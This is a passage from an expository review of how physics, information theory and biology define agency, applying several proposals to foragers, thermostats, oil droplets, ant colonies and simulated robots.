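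Information can bring an agent far more energy than it takes to acquire. At room temperature, acquiring one bit generally takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. If the food is a hamburger containing a million joules, knowing where it is gains the forager half a million joules on average. In a more detailed simulation, Kolchinsky and Wolpert placed food at one of five sites in a row and an agent at the middle site, from which it could also reach food at either neighbouring site. The agent started with log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information about the food's location. Only 1.37 of these bits were semantic, because it made no difference to the agent which of the three nearest sites had the food.

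Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. On one version of their measure, the positions of the last patches of snow in late spring contain semantic information about the shade, because the patches lie in shaded hollows and would melt if we moved them to random places. But nobody would call the patches agents. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define a measure for information that a system acquires over time, which suits agents better because a bacterium keeps measuring its surroundings and responding to what it finds, while the snow stays where it is.

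### A forager with a faulty sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the idea to a simulated forager in a large square field. The forager travels in a straight line at a constant speed, burning fuel, until it detects food. It then turns towards the food and collects it once it is within a quarter of the detection range. Viability here is the forager's average lifetime.

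The researchers scrambled the forager's information by making its sensor point in slightly wrong directions. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels, starting each forager with half a tank of fuel. Small errors made almost no difference to its lifetime. Once the sensor could be off by more than about 14.5 degrees, which corresponds to about 3.6 bits of information per detection, the forager began to miss its targets and died sooner.

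The threshold follows from geometry. If r is the distance from which the forager can collect food and R is the distance from which it can detect food, the largest harmless error is the angle whose sine is r/R. With a larger error, a forager heading for food at the edge of its detection range may pass too far away to collect it. Because the threshold depends only on r and R, it stayed the same when the researchers changed the forager's speed or had it search by wandering at random. The study shows that the method works on a moving agent and gives an intelligible answer, but not that it can find an agent, because the researchers had already decided what the forager was and which correlation to scramble.

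They also calculated that above a certain speed, the forager finds so much food that it is practically immortal even with a useless sensor, so the sensor's information no longer affects its survival. If semantic information is what makes something an agent, this forager isn't one, although it has the same sensor and turns towards food just as before. An animal in a well-run zoo would lose some of its agency for the same reason. This is hard to accept if agency is a capacity, since a capacity doesn't disappear when its owner no longer needs it. A better test would be whether the information would matter in some range of harsher environments, but then someone has to choose the range.

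### What the observer still chooses

Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as "endogenously defined", meaning that it comes from the system's dynamics and not from an outside standard. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, agree and call it an emergent property of an agent interacting with its environment. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function. Kolchinsky is a co-author of all three papers. The claims are partly compatible, because a forager's lifetime is a fact about the forager even if the scientist decides to use it as the measure of viability.

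The choice of how to measure viability can matter. If viability were measured by negative entropy, freezing an animal solid would be an improvement, since a frozen body has fewer states available to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their measure doesn't track identity, because a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They could instead use the probability that a system is in one of its viable states, but they would need to know which states those are. This is extremely difficult even for *E. coli*. One estimate is that its atoms have about 2 to the power of 46 million possible arrangements for every living one. The choice is harmless for some purposes. Sowinski and colleagues found the same threshold whether they used the forager's average lifetime or other points in the distribution of lifetimes.

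The observer also chooses the timescale, the starting conditions and what to count as the system. A bird's memory of where it hid food doesn't affect whether it survives the next minute, but greatly affects whether it survives the year. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest removing these choices by searching for the systems, timescales and starting conditions that give the highest values of their measures. This could in principle find agents automatically, but they leave open which measure to maximise.

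It is difficult to distinguish an agent from a group of agents using semantic information alone. A hundred birds that each hide and find food independently have a hundred times as much semantic information as one bird, so maximising the amount would favour the flock. Dividing the semantic information by the total information doesn't help, because the ratio is the same for the flock and the bird. The integration test of Biehl, Ikegami and Polani would distinguish them, since independent birds don't form an integrated pattern. A criterion that combined the two proposals might therefore come closer to fixing an agent's boundary than either alone. It would succeed if it selected the same systems over a wide range of reasonable timescales and measures of viability. If small changes in those choices led to different systems, the boundary would still depend largely on the observer.

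When researchers apply the method to systems that don't maintain themselves, the observer's role is obvious. Today's synthetic cells aren't alive, so *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* proposes judging them by whether they complete a predefined task, such as releasing a toxin that kills cancer cells. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, goes further and no longer makes viability central, so the method can assess whether information has causal power in any living, non-living or technological system. This more general measure no longer identifies anything as the system's own goal.

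### Agents that sacrifice themselves

A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. If we scrambled its information about the intruder, the bee would be less likely to sting and more likely to survive. The information therefore has negative value by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, as it does for the forager that goes to the wrong site. But stinging intruders is normal behavior for a honeybee, so it seems wrong to call it a mistake.

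We could treat the colony as the system instead. The bee's information about the intruder then has positive value because it helps the colony persist. This works for bees because a colony maintains itself, but it makes the colony the agent rather than the bee. A salmon that dies after spawning has no colony, so we would have to appeal to its descendants.

The fitness value of information, a measure that Bartlett and colleagues discuss, is similar but uses the growth of a population in place of survival. Suppose each year is wet or dry with equal probability, and a seed grows only if it is the right type for that year. A plant that can't predict the year does best in the long run by producing half its seeds of each type, so half are wasted. With a perfectly reliable cue, which carries one bit of information, it can produce only the right type, and its line multiplies by twice as much each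 year. The calculation is precise, but it doesn't require us to care about the line rather than the plant.

Someone who dies to save a stranger is harder to account for, because neither the person nor their lineage has to benefit. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that staying in existence is almost always necessary for achieving other goals, and that a good viability function captures this common element. Persistence may therefore be good evidence that something is an agent, even if it isn't always the agent's goal. The bee counts as an agent because it uses information about flowers to stay alive, and how it responds to an intruder is a separate question. But accepting this means giving up the idea that self-maintenance determines all of an agent's goals.

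Bartlett and colleagues describe an experiment that could show how far physics can go towards identifying a system's goals. Self-copying molecules would be placed in a reactor with a constant flow of fresh material and exposed alternately to weak green light and strong orange light, which favour different molecules. During pauses between these periods, the mixture would drift back towards equilibrium. If it drifted at the right speed, its composition would preserve a trace of the previous light, and production should then increase in proportion to the information that one period gives about the next. A positive result would show that information can contribute to the growth of a chemical system to which nobody has assigned a task. It wouldn't show that growth is the mixture's goal, because no measurement of the reactor gives us a reason to treat growth as success.

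### Between the system and the observer

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in the preprint *Agency at the Interface*, propose to define agency by comparing what a system does for itself with what an observer says about it. They point out that physicists choose large-scale variables for convenience, but that some systems also produce their own. A cell's signalling network, for example, responds to certain differences between molecules and not to others, regardless of what a biologist finds useful to record. Horibe and Suzuki call this internal coarse-graining. They add that the resulting variables constrain the small-scale processes that produce them. They call this downward causation, in a weak sense that doesn't require violating microscopic laws.

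Horibe and Suzuki's definition refers to two gaps. The internal gap is the difference between the state that the system's organisation anticipates and the state that occurs. For example, bacteria normally swim towards certain sugars and amino acids, but turn round when the concentration becomes harmful. Horibe and Suzuki interpret the mismatch as a signal that drives this correction. The external gap is the difference between the system's own dynamics and an observer's model, which describes the system as if it were pursuing a goal.

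Under Horibe and Suzuki's proposal, a rolling stone isn't an agent because it has no internal coarse-graining. The Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed by direct physical coupling, isn't one either. Large language models compress information and use the result to determine what they do next, but Horibe and Suzuki exclude them because designers set the objectives that shaped them. A bacterium qualifies as a minimal agent, and humans are at the top of the scale. Usefully, the proposal lets an agent fail and remain an agent. For example, someone with an anxiety disorder may keep expecting threats that never come, and on this account the persistent mismatch is a sign of an organisation trying to regulate itself.

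The external gap is less convincing. Horibe and Suzuki see that if the gap were only a matter of the observer's model making wrong predictions, a biologist could deprive a bacterium of its agency by producing a better model, so they say the gap isn't about prediction. Even a perfect model would leave open whether the system's organisation came from its own activity or from a designer. But then agency depends on where the organisation came from, and the comparison with an observer adds little.

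Horibe and Suzuki's evidence also concerns the wrong system. *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because warmth tends to come before a loss of oxygen in its usual surroundings. When experimenters reversed this relationship, the bacteria evolved to weaken the response. Horibe and Suzuki conclude from this that the system reorganises itself in ways that a fixed model can't capture. However, natural selection changed the population over many generations, without any individual bacterium having to revise its response. The example would support calling the lineage an agent at least as well as it would support calling the bacterium one.

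Horibe and Suzuki accept that the measures available for their framework are still evaluations from outside. An experimenter could make the external gap testable by specifying in advance which models the observer may use, then changing a single cell's surroundings and checking whether any of those models predicts its response. The result would depend on which models were permitted, as it does in *Agents and Devices*.

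A cell that an engineer built as an exact molecular copy of a living one would be a harder test. It would repair its membrane and search for food as the original does, but its organisation would have come from a design. If Horibe and Suzuki counted it as an agent because of what it now does, their condition would be close to closure of constraints, and the observer's model would be irrelevant. If they didn't count it, two cells in the same physical state would differ in agency, and no one could tell which was the agent by examining the cells alone.

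## Which systems count as agents, from electrons to ant colonies

The definitions of agency differ as sharply over ordinary systems as they do over an engineered copy of a cell. The table below applies the five views to ten systems. A dagger (†) marks a verdict that a supporter of the view, or of a close variant, has given. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

All ten systems are agents in Rovelli's wide sense whenever they affect something and the description leaves out what moved them. The first column of verdicts therefore uses his narrower notion of an independent agent, whose large-scale behaviour is unpredictable and irreversible. The last column shows whether attributing a goal to the system predicts its behaviour better than describing its mechanism does.

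| System | Independent agent | Models its surroundings | Maintains itself | Causal whole | Best described by a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No | Unknown | No† |
| Electron | No | Yes and no† | No | No | No |
| Rovelli's warm body | Yes† | No | No | Unknown | No |
| Candle flame | Yes | No | Probably not | Unknown | No |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | Only with the room | Depends on the frame† |
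| Self-propelled oil droplet | Yes | Doubtful | No | Unknown | Doubtful |
| Virus particle | Doubtful | Yes | No† | Unknown | Doubtful |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes† | Probably | Yes |
| Chess program | No† | Yes | No | Depends on the hardware | Yes |
| Ant colony | Yes | Yes† | Probably | Unknown | Yes |

The bacterium and the ant colony are the only systems that no view excludes. The rock's classification comes from Kenton and colleagues, and the virus's comes from Moreno and Mossio. Barzegar and colleagues quote Moreno and Mossio as saying that viruses have the capacities of agents only as parts of larger systems such as cells. A virus particle still models its surroundings in the weak sense, because its surface fits some cells and not others, and the fit determines what happens next. Rovelli's later account of deliberation would include the chess program, which his 2020 account treats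 as fully predictable. "Unknown" is common among the causal wholes because the calculation requires a complete list of a system's elements and how each affects the others, which cannot be obtained for a flame or a virus.

### A flame and a droplet

A flame's processes sustain each other, but the flame can't make up for a shortage. If less vapour reaches it, it gives off less heat and vaporises less wax, which makes the shortage worse. A starving bacterium, by contrast, swims off and may reach better surroundings. The flame also doesn't model its surroundings. It leans in a draught but retains no trace of the draught once the air is still.

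The oil droplet looks more like an animal. One common kind swims through soapy water while slowly dissolving in it. Fresh soap lowers the surface tension on one side of the droplet, so the surface flows towards the side with higher tension, and this flow pushes the droplet towards the fresh soap. The droplet leaves a trail of used soap, so it keeps moving and tends to avoid its own path.

Fresh soap dissolves the droplet faster, so its movement shortens its existence, and by Barandiaran and colleagues' definition it isn't an agent, even though it may look under a microscope as if it is searching for food. It is harder to say whether the droplet has a model. The trail of used soap records where the droplet has been and affects where it goes next, but the trail is in the water, outside the droplet. The droplet and its trail together might satisfy Barzegar and colleagues' definition, even if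 the droplet alone does not.

### The thermostat

The thermostat divides the views more clearly than any other system in the table. Suppose it turns the heating on at 19 degrees or below, turns it off at 21 or above, and leaves it unchanged in between.

For an engineer who studies the boiler and ignores the room, the thermostat is an agent in Rovelli's wide sense. It isn't an independent agent, because the temperature and the switch's current position determine what it does. Rovelli classifies a computer that controls a door as an internal agent, and the thermostat belongs in the same class. The one small exception occurs when the room is very close to 19 degrees. A chance movement of air can then determine whether the switch closes now or a few seconds later, so the large-scale histories briefly branch.

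The thermostat is the simplest kind of agent under Barzegar and colleagues' definition. It sorts temperatures into three categories and uses the result to control the heating. It also keeps a minimal record of the past, since at 20 degrees the switch's position shows which limit the room last reached.

The thermostat meets only one of Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions. It changes the conditions of its interaction with the room by switching the heating on and off. But its manufacturer decided what counts as part of it, and the household decides which temperature is right. The thermostat isn't harmed if the room cools to five degrees. A thermostat that drew its power from the boiler's heat would come a little closer to being an agent, because switching wrongly could stop it working, but it still wouldn't make or repair its own parts.

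A simplified thermostat with a single switching temperature has zero integrated information (Φ), because signals run only from its sensor to its switch. But the heating also affects the room, and the room affects the sensor. Suppose the room is either cold or warm. At each step, a cold room turns the heating on and a warm room turns it off, while the room becomes warm if the heating was on and cold if it was off. The room and the heating determine each other's next state, so together they form a causal whole, although the thermostat alone does not. If there is an agent here, it includes the room, and its environment is the weather outside.

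The fifth view compares descriptions. Suppose an observer sees the thermostat respond correctly to five cold readings and five warm ones, and considers three possible goals: keeping the room near 20 degrees, making it as warm as possible, and making it as cool as possible. The formulas in *Agents and Devices* then give the following result.

1. An agent of unknown reliability makes ten best choices in a row with an average probability of 1/11. Only one of the three goals fits the behaviour, so the agent description scores about 1/33, or 0.030.
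2. A device with an unknown habit for each kind of reading gives the same response five times in a row with a probability of 1/6. It does so for both kinds of reading, so the device description scores 1/36, or 0.028.
3. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is therefore about 52%.

After 50 readings of each kind, the probability that the thermostat is an agent rises to 90%, although the thermostat hasn't changed. But if the observer gives the rule "on when cold, off when warm" half the weight among devices, the probability is only 6% after ten readings and less than 1% after a hundred. Anyone who knows how thermostats work will use that rule and so conclude that this one is a device.

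Abel and colleagues use the thermostat to show how easily we can attribute goals. They point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, an agent would change its behavior if its actions had a different effect. Suppose an electrician connects a working thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The thermostat isn't an agent by this criterion, because it keeps following the same rule. The electrician, who would notice the mistake and change the wiring, is an agent.

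### Which definitions contain which

Rovelli's wide definition contains all the others, because an agent of any kind can affect something and we can always leave out what moved it. Most of the other definitions merely overlap, as a few counterexamples show:

- A thermostat models its surroundings but isn't an independent agent. The warm body is an independent agent but has no model.
- A simulated creature whose signals run only from its sensors to its motors can model its surroundings without being a causal whole. Two lamps that copy only each other are a causal whole, but they take in nothing from outside and so model nothing.
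- A chess program is best described by its goal of winning, but it doesn't maintain itself. Egbert and colleagues' simulated bacteria maintain themselves in a rudimentary way, but the rule "tumble more when the catalyst is plentiful" may predict their movements as well as any goal does.

Self-maintenance may require a causal whole, since processes that sustain each other must affect each other. This is a conjecture, because mutual influence doesn't guarantee that integrated information peaks at the organism's boundary.

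Barzegar and colleagues say that their modelling definition corresponds to a subclass of the agents in Barandiaran and colleagues' biological account. They also say that the biological account is less minimalist than theirs because its notion of normativity is stronger. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a less demanding definition should include more systems, not fewer. A thermostat, for example, satisfies the modelling definition but not the biological one, because it doesn't maintain itself.

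The reverse containment, that every agent under the biological definition is also one under the modelling definition, is more plausible. A system that regulates its exchanges with its environment has to respond differently to different conditions, and so sorts them. The simulated bacterium does this through the concentration of its catalyst. The containment holds if all such regulation counts as modelling. Someone who denies that simple organisms model anything will reject this containment too, and conclude that the two classes merely overlap.

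The passage makes better sense as a two-stage procedure that first selects the autonomous systems and then selects those that model their surroundings. This gives a subclass of the autonomous systems, but it excludes the atom and the group of four electrons, which Barzegar and colleagues elsewhere allow to be agents. It also doesn't quite give a subclass of the biological agents, because a simulated bacterium with the reversed rule, which swims away from good food, would pass both stages. It has a metabolism that sustains itself and responds to its surroundings, but its behaviour does nothing to keep it in existence. If the first stage applied the whole biological definition instead, the result would be a subclass of the biological agents by construction, but the modelling definition could then not be the less demanding one.

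### What "scalable" can mean

Barzegar and colleagues' definition is scalable in the sense that it applies to systems of any size, and they apply it to atoms, ants and anthills without changing its wording. The self-maintenance definition applies to cells, animals and perhaps colonies, but not to anything as small as a molecule, because a single molecule doesn't contain processes that rebuild one another. This limit is hardly a defect, since the definition of a lake doesn't apply to a single water molecule either.

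"Scalable" can also mean that agency comes in degrees. Barzegar and colleagues hold that a more complex model makes a more complex agent. Abel and colleagues interpret the biological definition as yes-or-no but see room for a version with degrees. A larger system isn't necessarily more of an agent. On most of these views, a hurricane is less of an agent than an ant, or not one at all.

The word's third use is to claim that agents can contain other agents. A definition might apply at every size and still rule out nested agents, for example by counting only the most integrated system in any region. Integrated information theory applies such a rule to consciousness but not to causal borders, so one border can lie inside another, as in the yeast model. Barzegar and colleagues allow both the ant and the anthill to be agents, each in its own context. This leaves it unclear whether both can be agents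 in a single description.

### Ants and their colony

Many ants lay a scented trail as they carry food home, and other ants tend to follow the strongest trail. Suppose two paths lead to the same food and one is half as long as the other. Ants on the short path return sooner, so its trail builds up faster and attracts more ants, which strengthen it further. The trail on the long path evaporates, and the colony ends up using the short path, although no ant has compared the two.

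The trails work much like the weights in projective simulation, with evaporation in place of forgetting. They are part of a single ant's surroundings, but for the colony they are a memory that sorts paths into better and worse and guides what the colony does next. The colony can therefore have a model that none of its ants has, but only if we count the marked ground as part of the colony. Barzegar and colleagues' view that the boundary depends on perspective is useful here.

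A colony also plausibly maintains itself. Workers feed the queen and the young, the queen lays eggs, and the young become workers. Each process would stop without the others. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk argues that a definition of agency based on autonomy can show that groups and combinations of humans and machines are agents, while one based on intention can't. She also notes that Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency don't mention being alive. We can therefore ask whether a colony is an agent without first deciding whether it is an organism.

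Watson (2023) argues that a system's agency can exceed the sum of its parts' agency. If so, an ant colony could have more agency than its ants combined. Watson combines ideas from dynamical systems, combinatorial problem-solving and connectionist learning, in which a network learns by changing the connections between its units. He doesn't offer a strict definition of minimal agency.

Conflicts among parts can illustrate how a whole might do more than its parts. Suppose four units, A, B, C and D, can each be black or white. A and B together earn three points if they match, as do C and D, while A and C earn one point if they match, as do B and D. If A and B are black while C and D are white, the total is six, and no unit benefits by changing colour alone. If A turns white, for example, it gains one point with C but loses three with B, and the total falls to four. But if B then turns white too,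 the total rises to eight. Units that each pursue an immediate gain stay at six, whereas a system in which A and B have learned to change together can reach eight.

This gives a measurable sense in which a whole can do better than its parts, but resolving conflicts isn't enough for agency. When a blacksmith heats metal and lets it cool slowly, random motion carries the atoms through worse arrangements into better ones, but nobody considers the metal an agent. A better sign of agency would be that the system resolves conflicts better as it gains experience. Biologists could test an ant colony for this by giving it a series of similar problems, replacing the ants that solved the earlier problems, and checking whether the colony still improved.

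### Testing how a system processes information

Two recent proposals aim to replace such case-by-case judgements with measurements. One is Kagan and colleagues' necessary condition that a system belong to Class III, in which its own activity changes the way it processes its input. If Iₜ is the input at time t, Rₜ the output and εₜ noise, then

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

T is the operation that turns input into output, and G is the rule by which each output alters the next operation.

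Kagan and colleagues simulated three devices, one for each of their classes. The simplest switched between two fixed levels of amplification. The next was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received before. The most complex, an adaptive memristor, also adjusted the strength and offset of its own input according to slow averages of its past activity. When they fed each device a regular wave and plotted output against input, the switch gave two straight lines. The ordinary memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, which indicates memory, because the same input produced different outputs depending on what came before. The adaptive memristor traced a loop that gradually shifted. In another test, they raised the frequency of the wave from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second. The adaptive memristor's amplification increased, while the ordinary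 one's settled at a constant value.

The simulated switch represents a thermostat, but an outside signal turns it on and off at regular intervals regardless of its input, whereas a real thermostat responds to its input. A real thermostat doesn't fit the simplest class either. In that class, an observer who knows the amplification can recover the input from the output, apart from noise, but a thermostat gives the same output, "on", at 12 degrees and at 15.

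Separating a system's state from its operation raises a deeper difficulty. Kagan and colleagues say that an ordinary memristor has a fixed operation because its resistance changes according to a fixed law. But the adaptive memristor also adjusts itself according to fixed equations. If we count its adjustable quantities as part of its state, its operation never changes, and it fails the test. The result therefore depends on how we describe the device. This is awkward for Kagan and colleagues, because they object that Abel and colleagues' frame-dependent account makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system.

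A source of pure noise fails the test, as it should, because it contributes only the term ε and has no operation that its output could change. But a river seems to pass, because its output, the flow of water, cuts channels that alter what happens to the next rain. The condition therefore can't separate a squid from a river. This doesn't refute the proposal, because Kagan and colleagues claim only that the condition is necessary.

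### Choice, effect and asymmetry

*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) instead defines agency by three conditions on information. S is the state before an action, A is the action, and S′ is the state afterwards. H is uncertainty in bits, and MI is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

- Choice: H(A | S) > 0. The state doesn't completely determine the action.
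- Effect: MI(A; S′ | S) > 0. The action helps to predict the next state, even for someone who already knows the present one.
- Asymmetry: ΔH = H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′) ≠ 0. It is harder to predict in one direction of time than in the other.

They also calculate what share of all the uncertainty in the states and actions is shared between causes and outcome:

P = MI(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

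Hafez and colleagues prove that P can't exceed 1/2 in a classical system. To calibrate the measures, they simulated a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. It moves chaotically but performs no actions. In two batches of 300 simulations, P averaged 0.476 and 0.473, and ΔH was almost exactly zero. For a simulated running robot controlled by a trained program, P was 0.33 and ΔH was −0.56. They conclude that the robot has agency and the pendulum doesn't.

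Unlike Kagan and colleagues' condition, this definition can count a system that acts at random as an agent. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a machine tosses a fair coin and presses the lamp's switch if it lands heads. The lamp's state doesn't determine the toss, so there is choice. The toss determines whether the lamp changes, so there is an effect. The old state and the toss together determine the new state, but the new state alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about which old state and toss produced it, so ΔH is −1. By this definition the machine is an agent, with P equal to 1/3, almost the same as for the running robot.

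The asymmetry condition adds less than it seems to. Writing out both terms in full gives ΔH = H(S′) − H(S, A). If the system's states are as varied after the action as before it, this equals −H(A | S), so any such system that meets the choice condition also meets the asymmetry condition. If such a system has no actions, ΔH is zero whether its motion is regular, chaotic or completely random. The pendulum's result is therefore of little help in distinguishing physics from agency.

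The definition can also exclude a person who chooses. Suppose a woman always finds a door closed and opens it half the time, for reasons that the description leaves out. There is no uncertainty about S and one bit each about A and S′, and the door's final state shows exactly what she did. ΔH is therefore zero, so the definition doesn't count her as an agent, even though it counts the coin-tossing machine as one.

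The measures also depend on how finely we describe the state. For the robot, Hafez and colleagues sorted each variable into three ranges. A robot that always did the same thing in exactly the same state could still seem to choose, because slightly different states would fall into the same range. The measures may be more useful for monitoring than for defining agency. The researchers disturbed the robot or its surroundings in 168 trials. An alarm based on P, ΔH and the two uncertainties that make up ΔH detected 89% of the disturbances, while one based on the robot's reward detected 44%.

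### A threshold or a continuum?

Barzegar and colleagues expect agency to have a threshold. The philosopher Jason Winning, whose account they compare with their own, holds that agents are real but that no fixed boundary separates them from other systems. The form of a definition can decide this dispute before anyone examines a physical system, because a list of yes-or-no conditions always gives a threshold, while a smoothly varying quantity suggests a continuum. We need evidence to know whether a threshold exists in nature or only in the definition.

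Modelling has no obvious threshold, because a system can distinguish cold from warm more or less reliably. If cold and warm are equally likely, a sensor that is right 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits per reading, and one that is right 51% of the time provides about 0.0003 bits. The amount falls gradually to zero as accuracy approaches 50%.

Self-maintenance is more likely to have a threshold. In the simplified equation for Egbert and colleagues' simulated bacterium, the catalyst builds up when the resource supply is above a certain level and disappears when the supply is below it, so even a smooth change in supply can determine whether the metabolism lasts. How well a surviving bacterium regulates its surroundings could still be a matter of degree.

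Researchers could look for a similar point in synthetic cells by gradually strengthening the link between metabolism and movement. At each strength, they would measure how long the cells lasted, how much their survival depended on information about their surroundings, and whether they adjusted when their movements began to have different effects. If all three measures rose sharply at the same strength, that would support a threshold. If they rose gradually, agency would look more like a continuum, and if they rose at quite different strengths, it would look more like a group of separate abilities.

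The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with synthetic cells of different sizes, because changes that are sharp in large systems are gradual in small ones. A large body of water freezes at a definite temperature, for example, while a cluster of a few dozen molecules freezes over a range of temperatures. If the rise were steeper in larger cells, a gradual rise in the smallest ones would not be evidence against a threshold.
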